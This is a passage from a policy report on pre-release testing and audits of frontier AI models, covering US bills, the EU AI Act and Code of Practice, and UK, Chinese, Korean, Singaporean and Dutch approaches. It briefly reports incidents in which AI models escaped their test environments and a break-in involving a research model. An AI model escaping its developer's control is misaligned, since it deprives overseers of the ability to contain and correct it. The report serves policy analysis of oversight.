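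Two more California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with who would do such work. AB 1405, as introduced, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report misconduct by them. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification without forcing them to, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Much would therefore have depended on how strictly the attorney general chose the bodies.

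### An annual audit and an audit of each model

An independent examiner carries out Illinois' annual audit, but it isn't a pre-deployment audit because it examines a company once a year. A pre-deployment audit examines a particular model, along with the company behind it, before the model is released.

Suppose a developer releases new models in February, May, August and November 2028, and its auditor examines that year's work in January 2029. By then, the public has had the February model for eleven months, and the developer may have already withdrawn it. The auditor might find that the company signed off the May model's safety review a week after launch. That finding may lead the company to change its procedure, but it comes eight months after the launch, too late to protect anyone the model has already harmed.

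An auditor who examined each model before release would do four audits in the year and could warn the company each time. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their lowest assurance level, these audits would cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million a year. One annual audit at the next level up starts at about $1 million.

An annual audit of a company can also find problems that tests of individual models would miss. For example, testers working on one model at a time could easily have overlooked the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, while a company-wide audit would have had a better chance of finding it. Illinois has required only the annual audit, but a sensible law would require both a thorough annual audit and a shorter check of each major model, which could rely on the audit's findings.

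### Carnegie's advice to California

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, defends SB 53 as a way to reduce both the risk of entrenching rules that don't work by acting too early and the risk of allowing harm by waiting for proof. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies power to check their claims. Later laws can then build on what the state has learned.

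Much of this depends on decisions that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials distinguish serious incidents from trivial ones. An inspector could check whether a company followed a framework that names the tests, the thresholds and the person who signs off, but a framework that says only that the company "assesses catastrophic risks before deployment" would be almost impossible to break.

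Ziosi and colleagues also say that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first is the most pressing. The law lets the state verify a company's claims, but that requires people who can test a frontier model. Until California has them, it will mostly have to trust those claims.

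The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the group of experts on this subject is, but they don't discredit the report's advice, part of which would make things harder for both companies.

### Washington against the states

The administration has tried to stop states from writing such laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In February 2026, the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Republican wrote the bill, which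 passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate.

None of these steps cancels a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that only Congress can do that, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, agrees. The states' audit laws are therefore safest while Congress does not act, since a federal statute could abolish them, though it could also strengthen them.

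### What Congress has in front of it

By 1 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring tests or audits before release, but members had introduced or circulated several proposals. The proposals differ most in whether someone must examine each model beforehand and in who could then block its release.

The American AI Security Act would come closest to a compulsory pre-release test. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it on 10 November. Before first releasing a covered model, and again after substantially modifying it, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally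 deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but an overworked NSA would approve models by default. Anthropic's September and November releases came 48 days apart. If the bill had covered them and each review had taken the full 60 days, the reviews would have overlapped for 12 days, with other companies' models also in the queue. The bill was before two House committees in November.

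The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July, relies on audits and emergency powers instead. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft they had released in June. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), that draft required audits of leading developers twice a year in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats immediately opposed the draft, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

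The July bill keeps independent audits and adds incident reports and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill's strongest provision, under which the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would extend to models that a company never sells. But the Secretary would depend on auditors and the company's own reports to learn of the risk.

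As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, incident reporting and third-party audits, which Illinois now requires. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only less protective state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

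Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

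Involving a judge protects companies from arbitrary officials, and a threshold in dollars and lives is clearer than "unsafe". But few pre-release tests could establish a risk of that size with the confidence a court might want. GAO's investigators, for instance, could not say how much danger the chatbots they tested had added. Amodei's own proposal of 30 November would give regulators stronger powers than the draft does.

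Senators have discussed a broader version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a testing and verification process led by NIST. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

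The AI Kill Switch Act is sometimes grouped with these proposals, but it applies after release. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a system slowed or shut down after it had caused a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it.

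Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. The next Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and an NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters. But Trump could veto a mandatory testing law, and if every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

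## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and Asian governments examine models

The European Union has a binding law of the kind that Congress is still debating. Its AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models and reduce the risks they find. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has also been able to examine these models itself and fine developers that break the rules. The United Kingdom has a well-funded testing institute but no law that requires developers to cooperate with it. China, South Korea and Singapore each examine something different, so a good result in one country may not cover what another examines.

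| Government | What it mainly examines | Who does the examining | When | Must developers take part? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Safety of powerful models | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission if it chooses | The developer before release; the Commission when it has grounds | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Safety of powerful models | A government institute | Often before release | No |
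| China | Content that threatens public order | The provider or a firm it hires; officials handle the filing | Before a public launch | Yes |
| South Korea | Safety of very large models | The developer, which reports to a ministry | Throughout the model's life | Yes |
| Singapore | Reliability of finished products | The company or a tester it hires | When the company chooses | No |

### Which models the AI Act covers

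The strictest duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European rules but not the Californian law.

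A developer can calculate this number before anyone has tested the model, which makes it a practical trigger. But as training methods improve, new models below the threshold may be as dangerous as older ones above it. The Commission can therefore designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and says the figure is under review.

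The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. If a company plans a 100-day training run of 4 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate, the model will cross the 10^25 threshold on day 25. The company knows this when it fixes the plan, so the two weeks may run out before training starts. The company can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument.

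The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt from the additional duties, whereas the American voluntary framework appears to exclude open models.

The Act is less clear about models that never leave the company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act did not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission could reply that developers must also deal with risks that arise during development, and a court may have to decide.

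### The developer's own tests

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming), and to document that testing. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it.

The article doesn't require an outside evaluator. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the law more strictly in November. She told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

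Her description is closer to the rule in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, though that rule has exceptions. Under Article 55, developers that have not signed the Code must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying, and a developer confident in its own staff could try to argue that internal tests are enough.

### When the Code calls for outside evaluators

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details how a developer can meet the duties in Article 55. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

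Before putting a model on the market, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment, which must always cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers and explains why they keep the risk acceptable. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with a safety margin. The company still writes the criteria, as in its own safety framework, but it has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

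Qualified independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own staff doing so. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, adequate information security and, if they see trade secrets, an agreement to protect them. The company must give them suitable access, which can include the model's internal activity and a helpful-only version. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice the time METR had to test Opus 5.5.

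A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two situations.

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.** The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other reason to think the new model more dangerous.
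- **The company can't find anyone qualified.** It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It applies to one risk at a time, so a company might skip outside tests for manipulation but still need them for cyberattacks. Anthropic would find it hard to use the exception for Opus 5.5's cyber risks with Mythos 5.1 as the reference model, because Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test. A model released before July 2025 can also serve as the reference, even if no outsider examined it, provided the company has enough information about it and no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

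The second exception is easier to abuse. A company could deter evaluators by offering poor terms or little time, then report that nobody suitable had applied. Because the company would have to justify the missing evaluation in its report to the AI Office, the office should ask to see the terms it offered and the dates of its search.

The Decoder reported that the first draft called for independent testing before deployment "such as by the AI Office" and suitable third parties. The final text instead relies on evaluators that the developer finds.

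Outside evaluators have stronger rights after release, but these come too late to inform the decision to release the model. A signatory must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's older contracts, by contrast, required assessors to get written approval before publishing.

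### Why this is not a licence to release

The developer decides whether to release its model. Under the Code, it must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can release the model with an interim report that gives its reasons for going ahead, and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later.

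The full report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The company must also supply any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. An official could learn from five random samples what the test looked like, but very little about how often the model failed it. If the model misbehaved in 1 per cent of runs, five samples would have about a 5 per cent chance of including a bad one.

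The AI Office does not issue a certificate when it raises no objection, so a company would be wrong to advertise its model as "approved by Brussels". Samwald and colleagues state that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act.

The AI Act has a different procedure for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Providers of hiring software do the assessment themselves, but an outside body takes part for some other systems, including many that are part of regulated products. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the symbol found on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe.

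Article 83 of the EU AI Act lets national authorities restrict or withdraw an AI system if its CE mark, declaration of conformity or required registration is missing and the provider doesn't fix this. General-purpose models have no such mark or declaration. An employer could ask the seller of a hiring tool for the tool's declaration, but if the tool runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI could not supply one for the model. The tool needs its own assessment even if the model's developer has met every duty under Article 55.

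The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and the high-risk rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

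### What the Commission can do

The European Commission's powers under the AI Act increase in steps. *Article 91* lets it ask a developer for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of the member states. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. *Article 93* lets the Commission request safeguards if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It also lets the Commission request, where necessary, that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

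The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company doesn't learn what the tests were. On paper, this is far more access than the assessors working inside OpenAI have, and the developer can't withdraw it.

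Using that access takes people who know how to test frontier models. The Commission can appoint independent experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible safeguard against divided loyalties, but the groups with the most experience of testing these models, such as METR and Apollo Research, got much of it by working with the developers. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

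The same regulation contains the EU's nearest equivalent to a power to block a release. In urgent cases that risk serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can, before opening formal proceedings, order a developer to keep a model off the market if there is prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission would have to learn of the danger in time, and it often won't if the full report arrives after the launch. This matters most for open-weight models, because a recall can't retrieve copies that have already been downloaded.

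*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the EU's maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* adds that the higher of the two applies. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

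### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered security, monitoring after release, and independent external evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

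On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, and which cases had happened in Europe. Until it has this information, the Commission will struggle to prevent further incidents, even with strong legal powers.

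Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and investigations could follow. She also thought that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but the Act has no such rule. A developer can release a model with dangerous capabilities if it reduces the risk to a level it can defend as acceptable. OpenAI made that kind of argument for GPT-6 Astra.

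### The United Kingdom's institute

The UK has focused on testing and has no statute comparable to the AI Act. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Developers give it models voluntarily, often before release, and it has no legal right to models, documents or interviews. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute said that it is not a regulator and that developers remain responsible for their release decisions.

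The institute publishes reports on individual models, research on how to test them, and free testing software, including Inspect, a framework that other testers now use. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute keeps some methods and results confidential. If it publishes nothing about a new model, the public can't tell whether the tests went well, the results were too sensitive to release, or the developer never provided the model.

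Voluntary testing has worked better than its critics might have expected. Companies have continued to give the institute access to their models, even though its studies of GPT-6 Astra contain results that embarrass the developer. They benefit because the institute tests their models for free and can draw on the government's classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But a company that expects a bad result can still decline to be tested.

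In the July 2024 King's Speech, which outlines planned laws, the UK government promised to seek appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models. However, its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, citing severe risks to human rights.

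The committee's plan covers far more than frontier models, and creating a regulator for all of AI would take years. A short act could deal with the weakest part of the present system sooner by giving the institute a right to examine frontier models before release and publish its findings. Developers might become more guarded if required to cooperate, and hand over only what the law required instead of what the testers found useful. That would be a real loss, but the institute currently has no remedy if a developer refuses to cooperate.

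### China's filing before public release

China's rules apply mainly to the content that services offer the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, forbid content that is obscene, incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or promotes terrorism. They also require providers to prevent discrimination. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the authorities. The measures don't cover organisations that develop or use a model internally without offering it to the public in mainland China.

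*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, set numerical thresholds for this in February 2024. It lists 31 risks, from political content to commercial secrets. The provider, or a firm it hires, draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer, so a provider can't pass by blocking everything.

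These criteria are clearer than those in most Western safety frameworks, because a reader can work out exactly what would count as a failure. They are also lenient on dangerous knowledge, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That rate may be tolerable for rude remarks but not for instructions on making a pathogen. The document advises providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but sets no test for these abilities.

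Chinese law calls this a filing, not a licence, but a company that has to file cannot lawfully launch its service to the public before doing so. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of services that have completed the process, and had counted 302 by the end of 2024. Applications must show users the name and filing number of the model they run on. A user in China can therefore check whether a chatbot went through the official process, which an American user cannot do under the White House's secret framework. But a filing number shows only that the provider met rules mostly about content, and is not evidence about the risk of cyberattacks or loss of control.

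### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European law. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least a set amount of computing, currently 10^26 operations, which the government fixes by decree. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

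The Act doesn't require an outside auditor for these systems or make the developer wait for the ministry's approval. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the developer to stop or correct it, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. For a company that spends billions on training, the order and the publicity will matter more than the fine.

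The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy and lending. Operators must explain the systems' results as far as technically possible and arrange for human oversight. The Act encourages certification but does not require it.

Singapore tests products more than frontier models, and no general law requires this testing. In 2022, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched AI Verify, a voluntary framework built on 11 principles, including fairness, robustness and human oversight. Companies answer questions about their procedures and run software tests on their systems. IMDA stated from the start that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. In 2024, it added Project Moonshot, a set of tools for testing large language models and the applications built on them.

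In 2025, a pilot programme paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested finished applications, whose reliability depends on the model and on the documents, instructions and people around it. For example, a hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records needs to know how often the summaries leave out an allergy. The developer could not have measured this before releasing the model, because it didn't have the hospital's records. Accurate summaries don't show that the model would refuse to help with a weapon, so the hospital still depends on someone else having tested for that.

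## What the Netherlands has proposed

The Netherlands has no frontier developer and no government institute that tests frontier models, but in January 2024 its government explicitly called for pre-deployment audits. The call was a position for diplomats to defend abroad and imposed no duty on developers. The government did not repeat it in its July 2026 international AI strategy.

### The sentence of January 2024

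The Dutch government sent its *Overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI*, a policy document on generative AI, to parliament on 18 January 2024. In a table of actions, it writes, "We pleiten voor pre-deployment audits van de meest geavanceerde modellen" ("We advocate pre-deployment audits of the most advanced models"). In the same sentence, it calls for rules on making the weights of large models available.

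The official translation, the Dutch government's *The government-wide vision on Generative AI of the Netherlands*, is weaker: "Pre-deployment audits of advanced models should be advocated". It doesn't specify who should advocate them, and it leaves out "most" before "advanced". Leaving out "most" matters more, because a few teams could audit the handful of most advanced models, but "advanced" could cover hundreds, too many for the available auditors.

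The table lists the call among actions already under way, gives it no end date and assigns it to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The entry covers Dutch work in international organisations such as the United Nations. The government explains that the Netherlands can't make rules on its own for unsafe AI that companies develop elsewhere. It doesn't define an audit, name an auditor or propose what should follow a bad finding.

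The government worried that nobody can predict when a modern model will behave undesirably, or verify that the model has correctly taken in the objectives people give it. It wanted developers to test repeatedly for bias and scientists to be able to look "under the bonnet" of AI models. This call for scientists' access is the closest the document comes to a position on auditors' access, and black-box testing would not satisfy it.

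### What the government meant by an audit

Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked about the call in writing, and the State Secretary for the Interior answered on 27 June 2024 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2024). Members of the party Nieuw Sociaal Contract (NSC) cited the audits and asked the government to work out its position on safe AI internationally. They were concerned that people might lose control of the technology, and wanted an international AI strategy like the one the country already had for cybersecurity.

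The State Secretary replied that the government was concentrating on implementing the EU's AI Act. On audits, the State Secretary said that several large companies had promised at the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, to give access to their next models for "pre-deployment audits". The State Secretary was pleased that some of them had since given AI safety institutes such access.

Those institutes were carrying out voluntary third-party assessments, which are not audits in the strict sense. If the government meant such assessments when it said "audit", it was asking for more of something that already existed. A single answer to parliament does not establish how the government defined the term, and the sentence of January 2024 could be read more strictly, but the government did not offer a stricter reading.

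The NSC members also misstated the other half of the sentence. They wrote that the government was advocating "making available" the weights of large models, when it had asked for rules on doing so. Such rules might well restrict publication, since the government had warned that users can easily remove the safeguards from a model with public weights. The State Secretary's reply did not correct the mistake.

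Members of GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of two left-wing parties, asked what the Netherlands was doing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The State Secretary answered that the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to run adversarial tests, and that these can show how safe a model is in the real world. This answer overstates what the tests can show, since the developer may run them itself.

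### The letters of 2025

By 2025, the government was writing more about Europe's dependence on foreign AI. In a letter of 21 August, the Dutch government (2025) told parliament that the United States had an estimated 74 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 14 per cent and the EU 4 to 5 per cent. It wanted "minimal regulation" that would protect people's rights and create trust while leaving room for innovation. The letter doesn't mention audits, but its subject was digital autonomy, so the omission alone is weak evidence that the government had changed its mind.

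The letter helps explain why the Netherlands has no audit law of its own. The government wrote that the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, prevents countries from adopting stricter or conflicting national rules. If the government is right, the Dutch parliament could not itself require an audit before a company offers a frontier model in the Netherlands. It would have to get the requirement into European law.

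In its 12 December reply to the Advisory Council on International Affairs, the Dutch government (2025) agreed with the council's advice to keep Europe's existing digital laws and make sure they work. It noted that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and took this as a sign of the "Brussels effect", in which companies elsewhere adopt European rules because they want to sell in Europe.

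The signatures are some evidence for this, because the Code normally calls for outside evaluators before release. But Mistral is French, so its signature is not evidence of Europe's influence abroad, and some large foreign developers have not signed. In the same reply, the government supported simpler European legislation, as long as the laws still achieved their purpose. It also wanted Europe to present itself abroad more as an investor in trustworthy AI than as a source of restrictions. A new audit requirement would not fit well with that message.

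### The International AI Strategy of July 2026

Parliament's request for the strategy sought by the NSC members dates from a May 2024 motion by Jesse Six Dijkstra and others. Almost 26 months later, on 3 July 2026, the minister for foreign affairs, the minister for foreign trade and the state secretary for the digital economy sent the strategy to the Tweede Kamer, according to Security Management's *Kabinet presenteert internationale AI-strategie*. The Dutch government's English page on the strategy lists three challenges: competitiveness, sovereignty over AI, and responsible and safe use.

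The Dutch government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* does not call for pre-deployment audits, but four of its action lines deal with things that a system of audits would need.

| Action line | What the government undertakes | What it could contribute to an audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 | To explore, with like-minded countries, international oversight of powerful AI infrastructure, including "compute governance" (control over the computing power that AI needs) | Evidence of which models a company has trained |
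| 3.2 | To promote technical standards for safe, transparent and accountable AI, and explore a more active Dutch role in writing them | Criteria |
| 3.3 | To seek closer ties with the international network of testing institutes, and explore whether a Dutch AI safety institute is desirable and feasible | An examiner |
| 3.4 | To seek international agreements on safe development of AI, access to it and its deployment, and on transparency and responses to crises | A duty to undergo the audit, if other governments agreed to one |

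The commitments are loose. In July the government had not yet decided whether it wanted a safety institute, and it had set no budget or opening date for one. It said it would take account of the institutes that already advise it. Action line 3.4 is mainly about threats such as cyberattacks, disinformation and risky military uses of AI. An agreement on "safe development" could include audits, or it could be a general promise to be careful.

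The government has therefore neither withdrawn nor renewed its 2024 position. The strategy lists the 2024 document among the existing policies it builds on, and a 12-page text can't repeat every earlier commitment. But the strategy was the obvious place to develop a position that the government had assigned to its diplomats and that members of parliament had asked it to work out. The government will report on the strategy every two years, starting around mid-2028. Members who want to know sooner whether the Ministry of Foreign Affairs still argues for audits will have to ask.

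One aim of the strategy is to secure Dutch access to the most advanced models. This makes it harder for the government to demand audits, because a country that fears being cut off is poorly placed to set conditions. The government can pursue both if it treats information about a model's risks as part of the access it wants. A hospital or ministry can make better use of a powerful model if it knows where the model fails.

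### The European market

The Dutch government counts the EU's 450 million relatively prosperous consumers among its main strengths, because rules for a market of that size can influence what companies do worldwide. Such rules are the only means available to the Netherlands that could force an unwilling developer to undergo an audit. A company whose model had to be audited for Europe would probably sell the audited version elsewhere too, since training a separate model for each continent makes little sense.

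The Netherlands cannot make outside audits compulsory under the AI Act on its own. The European Commission would have to propose an amendment, and the European Parliament would have to approve it, along with at least 15 of the 27 member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Netherlands has only about 4 per cent. The Act's most recent amendment, in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so governments have lately been more interested in easing the Act's requirements than adding to them.

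Tightening the Code of Practice would be quicker. The Netherlands has a seat on the board of member states that advises on the AI Act, and could press for narrower exceptions to the rule on outside evaluators. For instance, it could argue that a company should be allowed to skip outside tests only if outsiders have examined the older model it uses for comparison. This would bring the Code closer to requiring a real audit, but the Code would bind only the companies that sign it, and they would still decide whether to release their models.

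A European rule also can't stop a developer from releasing a model elsewhere first. If an audit took two months and the developer launched in the United States in the meantime, Dutch companies would be two months behind their American competitors, and people outside Europe could already misuse the model. If the developer published the weights, anyone in the Netherlands could download them on the first day.

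### The chip industry

The Dutch government wrote in 2024 that almost all the lithography machines used for the most advanced AI chips come from the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print circuits on silicon. This does not necessarily mean that the Netherlands could refuse to supply the industry until AI developers accept audits.

The difficulty is that ASML sells its machines to manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, not to AI developers. The manufacturers make chips designed by companies such as Nvidia, cloud companies buy those chips, and developers use the cloud companies' data centres. The Netherlands would have to make the sale of a machine depend on the behaviour of a company that is several transactions away and that the buyer doesn't control.

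A refusal to sell new machines would also come too late to affect a model due for release next month, because machines already in factories would go on making chips. Once it took effect, it would hurt careful and careless developers alike, as well as companies that need advanced chips for other products. The Netherlands could also expect retaliation from the United States, whose models and computing power it depends on. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would do so much harm.

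The chip industry can still get the Netherlands into negotiations that a country of its size might otherwise miss. The most relevant would be on compute governance, because audits at the highest assurance levels depend on computing records and evidence from the chips. Dutch researchers and companies could help develop ways to produce this evidence, although building machines that print chips takes different skills from designing chips. This would give auditors better evidence, but someone else would still have to require the audits.

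### Standards

Setting standards suits a small country better, because the committees that draft technical rules need experts who attend meetings. The Dutch government notes that China works hard to influence international standards in its own interests. The government wants to take part in a more targeted way, and is helping to build a network that connects standards bodies with policymakers.

A standard could fill the biggest gap in the 2024 position by defining what counts as an audit. It should focus more on the auditor's work than on particular tests, which go out of date faster than committees can revise them. For example, it could require auditors to disclose who chose and paid them, list the access that the developer refused, and report the highest failure rate consistent with a clean result, all of which would still make sense after several generations of models.

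Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Companies could also use their greater numbers on a committee to keep a standard weak, and then advertise that they comply with it. Work on standards would therefore improve the audits that take place but would not cause any to happen. It would be most useful if the Netherlands also argued in Brussels for a duty to use the standard.

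### The presidencies of 2027 and 2029

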